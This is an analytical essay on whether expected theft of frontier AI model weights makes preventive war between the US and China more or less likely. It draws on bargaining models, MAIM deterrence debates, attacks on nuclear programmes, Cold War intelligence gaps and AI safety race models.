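If the state waits, the most it can receive today is the whole prize, worth 1. From the next period on, its chance of winning is only *p* − *d*, where *d* is its decline. Its rival then offers just enough to make fighting pointless, which leaves the state with what a war at those worse odds would bring. Waiting is worth at most

1 + δ × [(*p* − *d*)/(1 − δ) − *c*].

The state attacks if fighting now is worth more than waiting. Rearranged, that means it attacks if

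δ*d*/(1 − δ) > 1 − *p* + (1 − δ)*c*.

The left side is what the state expects to lose over all later periods. The right side is what its rival can use to keep it from attacking. The term 1 − *p* is the gain from getting the whole prize today for certain instead of with probability *p*. The last term appears because the state bears the full cost *c* if it fights now, whereas the poor terms it accepts later reflect that cost only at a discount.

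This is Fearon's condition, written from the declining state's point of view. If *p* is high, 1 − *p* is small and the rival has little extra to offer, so a strong state will attack over a smaller decline than a weak one will.

The speed of the decline matters as much as its size, because *d* is the drop in a single period. If a state's odds worsen slowly, its rival can compensate it for each small loss. Powell shows that in many kinds of conflict, including coups and civil wars, bargaining fails when power shifts by more in one period than the two sides together save by not fighting.

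For very patient states, Powell's version of the condition becomes simple. If war destroys a fraction *f* of the prize, the declining state attacks when its chance of winning is about to fall by more than

*f*/(1 − *f*).

A war that destroyed a tenth of the prize would be worth fighting to avoid a fall of more than 11 percentage points. If the war destroyed half the prize, the fall would have to exceed 100 points, which is impossible. A full nuclear exchange between the United States and China would presumably destroy more than half of whatever they were fighting over, so the commitment problem on its own gives neither a reason to start one.

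Limited attacks, such as sabotage or a single strike on a data centre, remain possible, but they also achieve less. Victory in the model ends the competition permanently, while wrecking a data centre might delay a rival by six months.

### A worked example with theft

As a hypothetical example, let δ be 0.9, which makes the prize worth 10 in total, and let war cost each side 1. The leader has a 0.7 chance of winning a war today and the laggard a 0.3 chance. In the next period, the leader's chance rises to 0.9 if the weights stay safe and falls to 0.5 if the laggard steals them.

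A leader that is certain the theft will succeed attacks, because fighting now is worth 0.7 × 10 − 1 = 6, while waiting is worth at most 1 today plus 0.9 × 4 later, or 4.6. A laggard that is certain the theft will fail also attacks, because fighting now is worth 0.3 × 10 − 1 = 2 and waiting is worth at most 1.

With these numbers in the condition, the leader attacks if it expects its chance of winning to fall by more than about 0.044, and the laggard attacks if it expects its own chance to fall by more than about 0.089. If the chance of theft is *q*, the laggard expects its chance of winning to fall by 0.2 − 0.4*q*, and the leader expects its chance to fall by 0.4*q* − 0.2.

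| Chance of theft | Laggard's expected decline | Leader's expected decline | Who has reason to attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.20 | −0.20 | Laggard |
| 25% | 0.10 | −0.10 | Laggard |
| 50% | 0 | 0 | Neither |
| 60% | −0.04 | 0.04 | Neither |
| 75% | −0.10 | 0.10 | Leader |
| 100% | −0.20 | 0.20 | Leader |

Peace holds if the chance of theft is between about 28% and 61%. Below that range, the laggard attacks because it has too little chance of catching up, and above it, the leader attacks because it has too little chance of staying ahead. In this example, expected theft stabilizes the competition only while both states think theft has a substantial chance of succeeding and a substantial chance of failing. They must also roughly agree on the chance, which is difficult when only the thief knows whether a theft has succeeded.

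These are separate checks for each state, not the solution of a single game. Each check assumes that the other state will dictate the later terms, which can't be true for both. If the leader always dictated, it would have no reason to attack in this example even if theft were certain, because it would keep everything the two sides saved by staying at peace. If each state instead expected a later share equal to its chance of winning, peace would hold for theft probabilities from about 3% to 86%. The range in the table is therefore probably too narrow, though the danger of attack still lies at very low and very high probabilities of theft.

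A higher cost of war calms the laggard well before it calms the leader. If war cost each side 2 instead of 1, fighting now would be worth only 1 to the laggard, which it could get by waiting, so it would have no reason to attack at any chance of theft. The leader would still attack if it put the chance above 64%. It would lose its last reason to attack only when war cost 6. (The condition needs care at these higher costs, because a state's later share can't fall below zero.)

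The leader also wouldn't attack if theft weakened it slowly. Suppose a stolen model reduced the leader's chance of winning from 0.7 to 0.5 over five periods, in steps of 0.04. No step would be large enough to make the leader attack. Theft would probably shift the odds that gradually in conventional war, but not in hacking.

### Attacking to keep a monopoly

In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, RAND's Burdette and Demelash (2025) study the same problem without a formal model. They consider the political consequences if rapid progress towards AGI continued. Their framework has four variables: the kind of power shift a state expects, how well an attack would work, what the state would lose by attacking, and how inevitable it thinks conflict with its rival is. The last variable includes the fear that a stronger rival would make excessive demands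 without going to war.

They then worked through three scenarios in which pressure for preventive action might lead to war. They concluded that war is unlikely, but that a state is more likely to attack to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to prevent one. A later version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, reaches the same conclusion.

If Burdette and Demelash are right, the argument that leakage stabilizes competition is weaker, because it is mostly about the laggard's fear of a monopoly. Theft would do most to prevent an attack by the laggard, which is less likely, and might encourage one by the leader. The condition above suggests one reason why the leader is more likely to attack, since a strong state has more to lose and is harder to compensate. A state with a monopoly on AGI might also think that its new capabilities would reduce its losses in an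 attack.

Theft changes both the expected shift in power and what an attack can achieve. A laggard that bombs a data centre can interrupt a training run and leave the leader without a finished model, but a leader that bombs one after a theft cannot undo the copying.

A leader that expected theft would therefore do better to attack the laggard's chips beforehand, so that a stolen AI model had less hardware to run on. It could achieve part of the same result peacefully if it stopped selling the laggard chips. Export controls may annoy Beijing, but in the theoretical model they reduce how much a theft would weaken the leader, and so reduce its motive to attack.

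Repeated theft might also affect the fourth variable. If Washington came to see years of spying and distillation as proof that conflict with China was inevitable, it would have less reason to wait for a better settlement.

Beliefs about AI affect all four variables. In *Import AI 430*, Anthropic co-founder Clark (2025) quotes a RAND finding that the odds of attack are highest when leaders expect AGI to bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also expect rapid change and "durable first-mover advantages", which theft would undercut. Clark points out that this puts people who advise governments in an uncomfortable position, because convincing a president that AI will transform the world could make an attack more likely.

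Many officials probably do not take superintelligence seriously yet. Rendall and colleagues expect policymakers with no experience of it to dismiss it as science fiction, and they count that complacency as one reason to doubt that states will fight a preventive war over it. They also doubt that an attack would reliably end a rival's programme. Of these two obstacles to war, complacency seems less dependable, because it could disappear within months if AI visibly began to improve itself.

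Some people in Washington already want to plan for an attack. In August 2026 CNAS published a report on the choices American policymakers would face as AGI emerged, from a world in which neither the United States nor China has it to one in which both do. The OECD's *US Think Tank Proposes Military Strikes on Chinese AI Data Centers* (2026), an entry in a public monitor of AI incidents, describes the report as suggesting strikes to stop China from reaching AGI first, and says critics called the idea reckless. The proposal comes from the leading state and aims to keep the laggard behind, which is the pattern Burdette and Demelash thought more likely, though preparing the option is still far from using it.

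American restraint towards the Soviet Union between 1945 and 1949 points the other way.

Burdette and Demelash suggest making attacks less effective by building dispersed, hardened and redundant data centres. Frelinger and Mueller want resilience for similar reasons. Such resilience would do more to deter a laggard, whose best target is one large training project, than a leader worried about stolen weights. The laggard might attack before the data centres were finished, just as it might attack before defences against theft were complete.

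### Whether China would notice and act in time

A preventive attack also has to come before the shift in power it is meant to prevent. In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, an analysis from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), Delaney asks whether China would manage to attack in time to stop an American bid for artificial superintelligence (ASI). He breaks the case for MAIM into three claims and gives his confidence in each.

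He estimates about a 70% chance that China expects the United States would reduce it to a minor power or overthrow its government if America alone had superintelligence. If China does expect that, he estimates about a 60% chance that it would delay American AI by at least six months through cyberattacks, sabotage or worse. If it did so, he estimates about a 60% chance that the United States would back down. Multiplying the three gives about 25%, his estimate of the chance that MAIM works as described.

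The first two claims together imply a 42% chance of a successful Chinese campaign of sabotage or attack. This could be consistent with RAND's low probability of war, because most of that 42% could consist of cyberattacks that never led to war. Delaney treats the claims as largely independent, though he acknowledges that China would be less willing to act if it expected Washington to escalate. His figures are one analyst's judgement, useful mainly for showing which step he doubts.

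He thinks China would probably notice. It has capable spies, and American laboratories probably can't stop it from following their technical progress. But knowing what a laboratory has built is easier than predicting how that system will affect the balance of power. Delaney adds that influential people in China are more likely than those in the United States to doubt that language models will lead to superintelligence. If the doubters are wrong, Beijing could have excellent information about the American project and still miss its importance.

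A Chinese attack makes most sense if AI's self-improvement takes months or a few years. If it happened much faster, China might see the danger too late to act. If it happened more slowly, the American lead might never become decisive, and China would have no need to attack.

China would find it harder to act against an American AI project than to notice one, because there is no clear moment at which a project becomes intolerable. The United States could expand its data centres a little at a time without giving Beijing an obvious occasion to act. Delaney replies that vague threats can also deter, and that China could start with small acts of sabotage to show what it would not accept. A strike with conventional missiles would be much more dangerous, because American commanders could not tell whether the long-range missiles coming towards them carried nuclear warheads.

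Delaney also names theft as a reason China might hold back, provided it could still steal weights deep into an intelligence explosion. But trying theft first takes time. Suppose Beijing plans to steal the American model in June and to attack in September if the theft fails. If the United States has used the model over the summer to design its successors, September may be too late. A laggard that foresaw this would have to choose between theft and attack in the spring, before it knew whether the theft would work. So a decent chance of successful theft might not prevent an attack if the leader was progressing too fast for the laggard to attack after a failed theft.

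Espionage gives the laggard warning of the leader's progress as well as copies of its models, and tighter security would reduce both. If Beijing could neither see into American laboratories nor steal from them, it might miss the moment to attack and so remain at peace, but it might also attack on a guess. Delaney suggests that people who want MAIM to work should not pursue the highest security level, partly so that rivals can see what they are facing.

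### Attacks on nuclear programmes

States have often faced the prospect of a rival acquiring nuclear weapons, and a few have used force to prevent it. In *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs*, Fuhrmann counts more than a dozen attacks since 1941 on nuclear facilities or materials in countries without nuclear weapons.

Past attacks on nuclear programmes had mixed results. British commandos failed to destroy a heavy-water plant in occupied Norway in 1942, and a large Allied bombing raid the next year set production back by only a few months. Iran did little damage when it bombed Iraq's Osiraq reactor in 1980. Israel destroyed that reactor in 1981 and heavily damaged a Syrian one in 2007, but each time it had a single crucial building to hit. Iran's nuclear programme later had at least half a dozen important sites, which made a successful attack much less likely.

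A frontier training project resembles Osiraq, at least for now, because it depends on a few enormous data centres. A stolen model is more like the later Iranian programme, or an even harder target, because the thief can move it to any cluster with enough suitable chips.

*Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* (Fuhrmann and Kreps, 2010) uses data on every case between 1941 and 2000 in which a state attacked another's nuclear facilities or seriously considered it. A 2009 version of the paper reports that neither fear of retaliation nor fear of condemnation seemed to deter attackers, contrary to what earlier scholars had argued. States were more likely to attack or consider attacking if they thought a rival might use the bomb or behave aggressively once it had one. Fuhrmann and Kreps concluded that states will accept substantial harm to themselves to stop a programme they find threatening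 enough.

Fuhrmann's survey names two sources of that perception, a history of violent conflict between the two countries and an authoritarian government in the country with the programme. Every preventive attack on a state without nuclear weapons was against a non-democracy, although Australia, Britain, France and India all considered building the bomb and some of them did. If the same pattern held for AI, an American strike on China would be more likely than a Chinese strike on America. Burdette and Demelash reach the same conclusion for a different reason.

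The US debate about China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s is the closest of these cases to a leader watching a laggard catch up. President Kennedy was deeply worried that China would become the fifth nuclear power and seriously considered stopping it by force. According to Fuhrmann, the options included striking Chinese facilities with tactical nuclear weapons and sending saboteurs from Taiwan. The United States held back, in part because officials thought the military consequences would be too severe, and China tested its first bomb in 1964.

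China then had an authoritarian government and had fought American troops in Korea a decade earlier, so both of Fuhrmann's conditions were present. It also had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with. If the United States would not attack even then, it should be much less willing to attack a China with a large arsenal. But a fifth nuclear power did not threaten to end American military superiority, and a president who believed the strongest predictions about superintelligence would see more at stake.

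This case also fits poorly with the statistical finding that retaliation doesn't deter. Both can be true if the expected harm from retaliation matters in some decisions but doesn't explain the overall pattern. Fuhrmann and Kreps studied targets without nuclear weapons, so their result shouldn't be applied to the United States and China.

Evidence about nuclear-armed targets is thin. Some Americans called for strikes on the Soviet Union in the 1950s, and the Soviet Union seriously considered hitting Chinese nuclear facilities during the border crisis of 1969, but neither attack happened. The only attack on a nuclear-armed target in Fuhrmann's survey came in 1991, when Iraq fired Scud missiles at Israel's Dimona plant and missed by a wide margin.

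Iraq was already at war when it fired them. So were the Allies when they attacked the plant in Norway, Iran when it bombed Osiraq, and Iraq when it repeatedly bombed Iran's Bushehr power plant. Outside existing wars, states have bombed nuclear facilities only a handful of times. An attack on AI data centres may likewise be most likely during a war that began over something else. A war over Taiwan is the obvious candidate. Rendall and colleagues think an AI race would make a crisis there more likely to turn into war, partly because the island makes so many of the world's advanced chips. Delaney expects strikes on American data centres to seem less outlandish once fighting over Taiwan has started. A government that would not start a war over a stolen model might still bomb the data centre running it during a war that had already begun.

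## Secret theft and planning for the worst

The calculations about preventive attack assumed that both states know today's balance of power and agree on the odds of a theft. Secrecy undermines both assumptions. Spies who copy a model have strong reasons to hide the theft, and copying leaves the original file in place.

### What each side does not know

The leader may not know whether anyone has stolen a copy of its model. If it finds traces of an intruder, it may not know whether the intruder took the public model, a half-trained version or an unreleased model months ahead of both. Even a leader that knew which version was stolen would have to guess how many copies the laggard was running. Satellite photographs of a data centre don't show whether it is running a stolen model or an ordinary website.

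The laggard knows what it stole, but not whether the leader has noticed. A leader that discovered the theft might say nothing, either to protect its own spies or because it was preparing to retaliate. The laggard also can't be sure that the stolen model was the leader's best.

A country that is behind in AI can't prove that it hasn't stolen the leader's model weights. Inspectors can count missiles, but nobody can show that a file is absent from every disk in China.

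Distillation is easier to detect than weight theft, because the distiller has to send its questions through the victim's service. The distillation accusations that American agencies made in September (Townsend, 2026, *US Agencies Warn China Is Systematically Extracting Frontier AI Capabilities*) are therefore weak evidence of whether anyone has also stolen weights.

### Suspicion as a cause of war

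In *Known Unknowns*, Debs and Monteiro (2014) study shifts in power that come from a state's decision to arm rather than from economic growth. If a rival can see that decision perfectly, there is no war, because the threat of a preventive attack deters the state from arming. If the rival can't see it, the state may be tempted to arm in secret and present the rival with an accomplished fact. The rival knows this and may attack without conclusive evidence that the state is arming.

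A simplified version with invented numbers shows how mistaken attacks arise. Suppose the leader would lose 100 points if the laggard completed a secret programme, and 20 points by launching an attack that was sure to stop it. With no evidence either way, the leader attacks if it puts the chance of a programme above 20%. The leader would always attack if the laggard always armed, and would never attack if the laggard never armed, which would tempt the laggard to start. The only stable outcome is in between, where the laggard sometimes arms, the leader puts the chance of a programme at 20%, and the leader sometimes attacks. Four out of five of those attacks hit a laggard that has no programme. If the leader lost only 10 points by attacking, it would be nine out of ten.

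In their fuller model, Debs and Monteiro also find that the more effective preventive war is, the more likely it is to be waged against a state that isn't arming. Their main case is the American invasion of Iraq in 2003. The United States was far stronger than Iraq and expected a quick victory, so it did not need to be very sure that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction to think the war worthwhile, and Iraq turned out not to have them.

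This requires a shift in power large enough to be worth a war, and an attack that can stop it. Weight theft is hard to detect, but an attack can't undo the copying, and China, unlike Iraq, could retaliate with nuclear weapons. If attacking China would hurt the leading state more than the theft itself would, no amount of suspicion would justify it. The model applies better to mistaken sabotage, such as an American cyberattack on a Chinese data centre that wasn't running stolen weights.

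### Doubt as a deterrent

Saddam Hussein had no weapons of mass destruction, but he rejected a suggestion that Iraq remove all doubt about this because he thought his enemies would then feel free to attack. Baliga and Sjöström (2008), in *Strategic Ambiguity and Arms Proliferation*, use his case to introduce a model in which keeping a rival guessing can take the place of having weapons.

In the model, a small power decides whether to pay for a weapons programme, which may fail, and then whether to admit inspectors. A big power decides whether to attack. The small power doesn't know which of three kinds of leader the big power has. A dove never attacks, a hawk always does, and an opportunist attacks only an unarmed country.

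Suppose there is a 30% chance that the leader is a dove, a 50% chance that it is an opportunist and a 20% chance that it is a hawk (the percentages are invented). If everyone can see what the small power has, arming cuts its chance of being attacked from 70% to 20%, which is a strong reason to arm. If nobody can see, the chance of attack is the same whether or not it is armed. Weapons then only reduce the damage from an attack, so the small power has less reason to buy them.

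This works only if weapons are neither too cheap nor too expensive. The small power would build very cheap weapons anyway, and would not build very expensive ones even under inspection. The big power must also fear that the small power's ruler is reckless, perhaps someone who would give weapons to terrorists. Otherwise an armed country would show its weapons to deter attack, and a country that showed nothing would reveal that it had none.

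Ambiguity also leads some opportunists to attack a country that turns out to be armed. For some values in the model, the big power gains from the ambiguity because the small power is less likely to arm, while the small power loses from these mistaken attacks. A big power that demands inspections gets better information, but the small power expects exposure and becomes more likely to arm.

For AI, the condition about cost matters most. Stealing a model is cheap compared with a nuclear programme, so a reputation for already having the leader's weights would not stop the laggard from trying to steal them. The reputation might replace something more expensive, such as a crash programme to train a rival model. Beijing could leave Washington unsure what runs on Chinese military networks and spend the money elsewhere. But this uncertainty would protect Beijing only if Washington had been considering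 an attack and thought a Chinese copy would make it more damaging to the United States.

Timing is the main reason suspicion provokes an attack in one model and prevents it in the other. In Debs and Monteiro's model, the leader attacks to stop weapons that are not finished, while in Baliga and Sjöström's, the opportunist holds back because the weapons may already be in place. Copying an AI model takes little time, but assembling enough chips to run it at scale may take months or years. A leader that suspects a theft might therefore want to strike while the laggard is still building data centres, and be more cautious once they are running.

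*Strategic ambiguity about military capacity with multiple adversaries*, a paper in the *Journal of Theoretical Politics*, combines the two dangers in one model. A country faces one adversary that would attack it for being weak and another that would attack to stop it from becoming strong. Whether the country should stay ambiguous about its strength depends on how hawkish the adversaries are and how accurate their intelligence is. The United States could play both roles toward China if some U.S. officials wanted to exploit China's weakness and others feared its progress.

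### When the two sides' estimates differ

In the earlier bargaining example, the leader has a 70% chance of winning a war today. That rises to 90% if its weights stay safe and falls to 50% if the laggard steals them. The leader has reason to attack if it thinks the chance of theft is above about 61%, and the laggard has reason to attack if it thinks the chance is below about 28%. So if the two states agree on the chance of theft, at most one of them has reason to attack.

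Suppose the leader puts the chance of theft at 0.7 and the laggard puts it at 0.2. The leader expects its chance of winning to fall by 0.4 × 0.7 − 0.2 = 0.08, which is more than the 0.044 it will tolerate. Fighting now is worth 6 to it, and waiting is worth at most 5.68. The laggard expects its chance to fall by 0.2 − 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.12, which is more than the 0.089 it will tolerate. Fighting now is worth 2 to it, and waiting is worth at most 1.72. Both states find an attack worthwhile because each expects its chance of winning to fall if it waits.

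| Leader's estimate of theft | Laggard's estimate of theft | Who has reason to attack |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20% | Laggard |
| 70% | 70% | Leader |
| 70% | 20% | Both |
| 20% | 70% | Neither |

Disagreement over whether theft will succeed is dangerous only when both sides are pessimistic. If the leader trusts its security and the laggard trusts its spies, both are content to wait, though one of them is probably wrong.

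The laggard soon learns whether its theft succeeded, but the leader may have to guess. Suppose the theft fails and the laggard expects no second chance, but the leader finds signs of a break-in and puts the chance that the theft succeeded at 70%. The laggard now knows it will fall behind, and the leader thinks it will probably lose its advantage, so both have reason to attack. The laggard can hardly correct the leader's mistake by announcing that it tried to steal the model and failed, since a successful thief would make the same announcement. In this example, a failed theft that looks successful is the most dangerous outcome, and the safest is a theft that succeeds unnoticed, because then neither side has reason to attack.

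These results depend on the earlier assumption that each state expects the other to dictate the later terms. If each instead expected a share equal to its chance of winning, neither would have a reason to attack at estimates of 0.7 and 0.2. Both could still have a reason to attack if the theft failed but the leader was nearly certain it had succeeded.

Uncertainty can also make states more patient. *Peaceful Uncertainty* drops the usual assumption that states know how power will shift, and has them estimate shifts from past and present capabilities. Commitment problems still cause wars in this model, but fewer than standard models predict, partly because states keep updating their estimates. Secret theft makes updating harder because the rival can't observe the most important capability.

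### Whether rivals can see enough for deterrence

Under MAIM, states sabotage a rival's bid for superintelligence before it succeeds, so they have to detect the bid in time. Jason Ross Arnold argues in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) that they probably can't do this.

One difficulty is deciding what to watch. Chips, computing power and data centres are the most visible signs of progress, but better algorithms or more efficient use of data can matter as much. DeepSeek's r1 surprised senior American officials in January 2025, even though the United States had been following Chinese AI for years. Progress may also come in bursts, too fast for spies to report it and governments to act. There are also many laboratories to watch, at least a dozen in the United States alone, and each may have several sites.

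Arnold worries that the United States might see China stockpiling advanced chips for a national cloud service, mistake this for a bid for superintelligence and sabotage it. Arnold also worries that it might miss a new model design and do nothing until China had an overwhelming lead. A government that fears missing a breakthrough more than sabotaging a harmless project will tend to attack on weak evidence. Its rival will know this and may decide to attack first.

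Spying is supposed to provide the missing information, but Arnold points out that the access needed to monitor a rival's progress could also let a state steal its secrets. A leading state that finds a spy in its network can't easily tell whether the spy came to monitor or to steal. If it responds with tighter secrecy, the rival has to guess more about its progress.

Hendrycks and Khoja accept that poor visibility and sudden breakthroughs make conflict more likely, but they blame the race for superintelligence, not MAIM, because governments would fear a hidden breakthrough even if no one had proposed a theory of deterrence. They think MAIM improves the situation by adding talks about red lines, graduated responses and, eventually, verification. They also think a threat can work without a precise trigger. For example, American generals have indicated that they might answer a sufficiently destructive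 cyberattack on critical infrastructure with nuclear weapons, and rivals seem reluctant to test how destructive it would have to be.

This is a good answer to the charge that MAIM creates the problem. Even *Against racing to AGI* (2025), which criticizes MAIM, grants that the risk of escalation also rises in an unrestrained race. It is a weaker answer to Arnold's doubt that MAIM would work. A vague threat can deter a state from taking down a power grid because everyone would notice the blackout, but a secret AI project might cross the line without anyone noticing. Deterrence also depends on what officials believe, and *Against racing to AGI* warns that, as with nuclear weapons, there may always be someone who hasn't got the message.

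A laggard that stole the leader's model could judge the leader's progress much better, because it could test the model itself instead of relying on evidence such as construction sites and job advertisements. But the copy would show only what the leader had built by the day of the theft, and the leader would learn nothing about the laggard.

In her chapter of the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Sarah Kreps argues that this kind of uncertainty is more dangerous than advanced AI itself. She thinks the most dangerous time is the period before AGI arrives, when states know that something powerful is coming but not how close their rivals are. She compares it to the years from 1945 to 1962, when American and Soviet uncertainty led to repeated crises. A faster move to AGI could therefore be safer, provided others can follow it. AGI might then help governments avoid misunderstandings by forecasting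 how a rival would interpret a blockade or a sanction.

Kreps's argument assumes a moderate level of transparency, in which governments can see published test results, the scale of training and similar signs of capability. Expected theft works against this transparency because a leader afraid of spies has reason to publish less and to keep its best model secret for longer. That would prolong the ambiguous period Kreps worries about, which she expected to be long, with full AGI 15 to 30 years away. Miles Brundage, in the same collection, predicted that by the end of 2027 computers would do almost every economically valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people. If he is closer to the truth, the ambiguous period may be shorter, but governments will have less time to agree on what to disclose.

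### Bombers and missiles that did not exist

A government that can't see a dangerous rival clearly may overestimate its strength, as American estimates of Soviet forces in the 1950s show. According to the CIA's *The Riddle Inside the Enigma*, the Soviet Union probably flew the same ten Bison heavy bombers past the reviewing stand more than once at an air display near Moscow in 1955. American observers thought they had seen at least 20. Allowing for aircraft under repair or elsewhere, analysts could then assume a fleet of up to 40.

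Fear of a "bomber gap" followed. In *Memorandum From John Eisenhower to Goodpaster*, the president's son, a White House aide, compared two official estimates. In 1957, officials expected the Soviet Union to have 400 to 600 heavy bombers and tankers by 1960. A year later, they expected 100 to 200. The Soviet Union built fewer than 100 Bison bombers in total.

The "missile gap" was a bigger error. After the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first satellite, an American estimate in December 1957 warned that the Soviets could have 500 operational intercontinental missiles between mid-1960 and mid-1961. According to the CIA's *History of the 'Missile Gap'* (1970), the February 1960 estimate was 140 to 200 launchers by mid-1961. The State Department's text of that National Intelligence Estimate shows that Air Force intelligence expected a number near the top of the range. In September 1961 the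 estimate fell to between 10 and 25, and analysts later reduced even that, so the 1960 forecast had been at least five times too high.

Analysts could monitor Soviet missile tests, so they had good evidence about those, but they had little about how many missiles the Soviet Union had built or where it had deployed them. According to a 1961 briefing note in the CIA file, they would have preferred to give no numbers, but thought the threat too important to leave them out. They also reasoned that finding no missiles did not mean there were none. In early 1960 an interagency group concluded that the Soviet Union had only one operational launch site, yet the official estimate stayed high for another year.

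American agencies would face a similar problem with stolen AI. They can download and test Chinese open-weight models, much as they tracked Soviet test flights, but they can't count the copies of a stolen model on a closed military network. If they reasoned as their predecessors did, they would take a lack of evidence of theft to mean that the thief had hidden it well.

Some of the alarm came from comparing unlike numbers. The Arms Control Association's *The Missile Gap Myth and Its Progeny* explains that officials compared the missiles the Soviet Union *could* deploy with those the United States *planned* to deploy. The Defense Department did not begin using an estimate of what the Soviet Union probably would do until January 1960. Governments could easily make the same mistake about theft. In the earlier example, a theft cut the leader's 12-month lead to 3 months. If the chance of theft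 is 30%, the expected lead is 9.3 months, but a government planning for the worst will act as though it were 3, even if no theft has occurred and the lead is still 12.

People who stood to gain from high estimates of the Soviet threat made the error worse. They included the Air Force, as well as Democrats who wanted to accuse President Eisenhower of neglecting defence. An American AI company seeking lighter regulation, or an agency seeking a larger budget, could likewise benefit from a high estimate of Chinese theft.

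Khrushchev encouraged the exaggeration. He boasted that Soviet factories were turning out missiles like sausages. When his son asked why, he answered that the number of missiles mattered less than American belief in Soviet power. Arms Control Wonk's *The Bomber Gap* (2012) calls the 1955 air display "deterrence on the cheap", which is close to Baliga and Sjöström's idea that doubt can substitute for weapons. The bluff may have deterred the United States, but it also gave Americans who wanted larger forces a powerful argument. According to the Arms Control Association, the United States never had fewer deployed intercontinental missiles than the Soviet Union during the supposed gap.

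Neither gap led to an American attack, so these cases are better evidence about arms-race stability than about war. Poor evidence also doesn't always lead to estimates this high. British analysts, working from much the same raw intelligence, came closer to the truth about Soviet intercontinental missiles, though they did worse on shorter-range ones. In the case of DeepSeek, American officials' estimates were too low.

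### When spying calms fears

Espionage eventually showed that both gaps were exaggerated. In June and July 1956, American U-2 spy planes flew over nine Soviet bomber bases and photographed no Bison bombers at any of them, according to the Cold War Museum's *The Impact of U.S. Aerial Reconnaissance during the Early Cold War (1947-1962)*. The CIA's *The End of the Bomber Gap* reports that the Air Force had claimed the Soviet Union had almost 100, and credits the photographs with ending the controversy.

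Yet the estimate of 400 to 600 bombers by 1960 dates from the following year. Photographs of empty runways showed what the Soviet Union had at the time, but not what it would build next. Missile estimates also took time to settle. The first successful Corona spy satellite narrowed their range in August 1960, but Day writes in *Of myths and missiles* that it took another mission in late 1961 to prove that the unexplored parts of Siberia were not full of hidden missiles.

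The spying also caused trouble. The Soviet Union shot down a U-2 in May 1960, and a summit in Paris collapsed soon afterwards.

A spy who copies a model's weights gains the capability as well as information about it, unlike a spy who photographs a bomber. A Chinese spy might find that the secret model in an American laboratory was only slightly better than the public ones, which should calm Beijing. If the model were a year ahead, Beijing would have more to fear, but it would also have a copy. Washington would get no such reassurance unless it spied on China in turn, and even a search that found no stolen weights might not convince an official who already suspected China had them.

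Historians could test which effect is usually larger by comparing each side's secret estimates of its rival with what the rival really had. They would need to check whether each major spying success moved the estimates closer to the truth, and whether arms spending or threats then fell. They would also need to include cases in which spies found that a rival was ahead, and count the crises that began when a state caught a rival's spies. The Cold War offers only a few such cases, and the relevant records on AI will probably stay secret for decades.

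A wargame could separate the effects sooner. Some teams playing the laggard would receive only vague rumours about the leader's best model, others an accurate report, and others the report and a stolen copy. The organizers would also vary whether the leader discovered the spying. If an accurate report alone made the laggard much less likely to attack, information would be producing the calming effect, and agreed inspections might provide it without a theft. If only the teams with a copy held back, the effect would come from having the capability, and better information would not be a substitute.

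## Whether a thinner lead means a faster and less careful race

Rendall and colleagues expect a race to superintelligence to leave less time for making AI safe and to draw people and money away from safety research. They also think officials might tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control of AI if the alternative seemed to be falling behind a rival. Theft would make this worse if rivals become less careful as the gap between them shrinks. Several economists and political scientists have modeled races in which taking precautions slows a competitor down, and not all of them conclude that a smaller gap leads to less care.

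### How a lead pays for precautions

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams racing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a fixed capability *c* and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (every precaution). Its score is *c* − *s*, because precautions slow it down, and the team with the highest score builds the AI. That AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. Success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. A team whose rival succeeds gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is its *enmity* towards that rival. At an enmity of 0, the team doesn't mind which team succeeds, and at 1 it finds a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

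Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety level *s*, the laggard can win only by cutting its own safety to just below *s* − Δ, and a victory that risky is worth *s* − Δ to it. Letting the leader win is worth (1 − *e*) × *s*. The laggard therefore has no reason to overtake as long as

*s* ≤ Δ/*e*.

In equilibrium, the leader sets its safety level at Δ/*e*, capped at 1. A higher level would tempt the laggard to overtake, and a lower one would add risk without any benefit.

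Capability and safety are measured on the same scale in this model, so a lead of 1 is just enough for the leader to take every precaution without falling behind. The table shows the chance that the leader's AI works without a disaster, assuming that taking every precaution would delay the leader by 12 months (an invented figure).

| Lead | Enmity 1 | Enmity 0.5 | Enmity 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 100% | 100% | 100% |
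| 6 months | 50% | 100% | 100% |
| 3 months | 25% | 50% | 100% |
| 1 month | 8% | 17% | 33% |

A theft that cuts the lead from 12 months to 3 raises the risk of disaster between bitter rivals from zero to 75%. It does not change the risk between rivals with an enmity of 0.25, or between bitter rivals if full precautions take only 3 months. The second case is roughly what people mean when they say that safety work is too quick to affect the race.

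Armstrong and colleagues assume that both teams know the size of the lead, but a leader that only expects theft doesn't know it. Suppose the enmity is 1, the lead is 12 months without theft and 3 months with it, and the laggard can see how careful the leader is before choosing its own precautions. A fully careful leader wins only if there was no theft. A leader at a safety level of 0.25 wins either way, but its AI works only one time in four. The leader therefore stays fully careful until it puts the chance of theft above 75%, then drops straight to a safety level of 0.25.

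This extension separates the effect of theft from the effect of expecting it. If the laggard steals the model and the leader stays careful because it doesn't suspect the theft, the laggard wins with a safety level of about 0.75, and the risk of disaster is 25%. If the leader is nearly sure of a theft, the risk is 75%, even if nobody stole anything. In this example, a false alarm is three times as dangerous as an unsuspected theft.

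### What rivals learn about each other

A thief also learns how good the leader's model is. Armstrong and colleagues found, to their surprise, that such knowledge can make a race more dangerous. If two teams have an enmity of 1 and capabilities drawn at random between 0 and 2, the risk of disaster is 0% when neither team knows any team's capability, including its own, 33% when each knows only its own, and 42% when each knows both.

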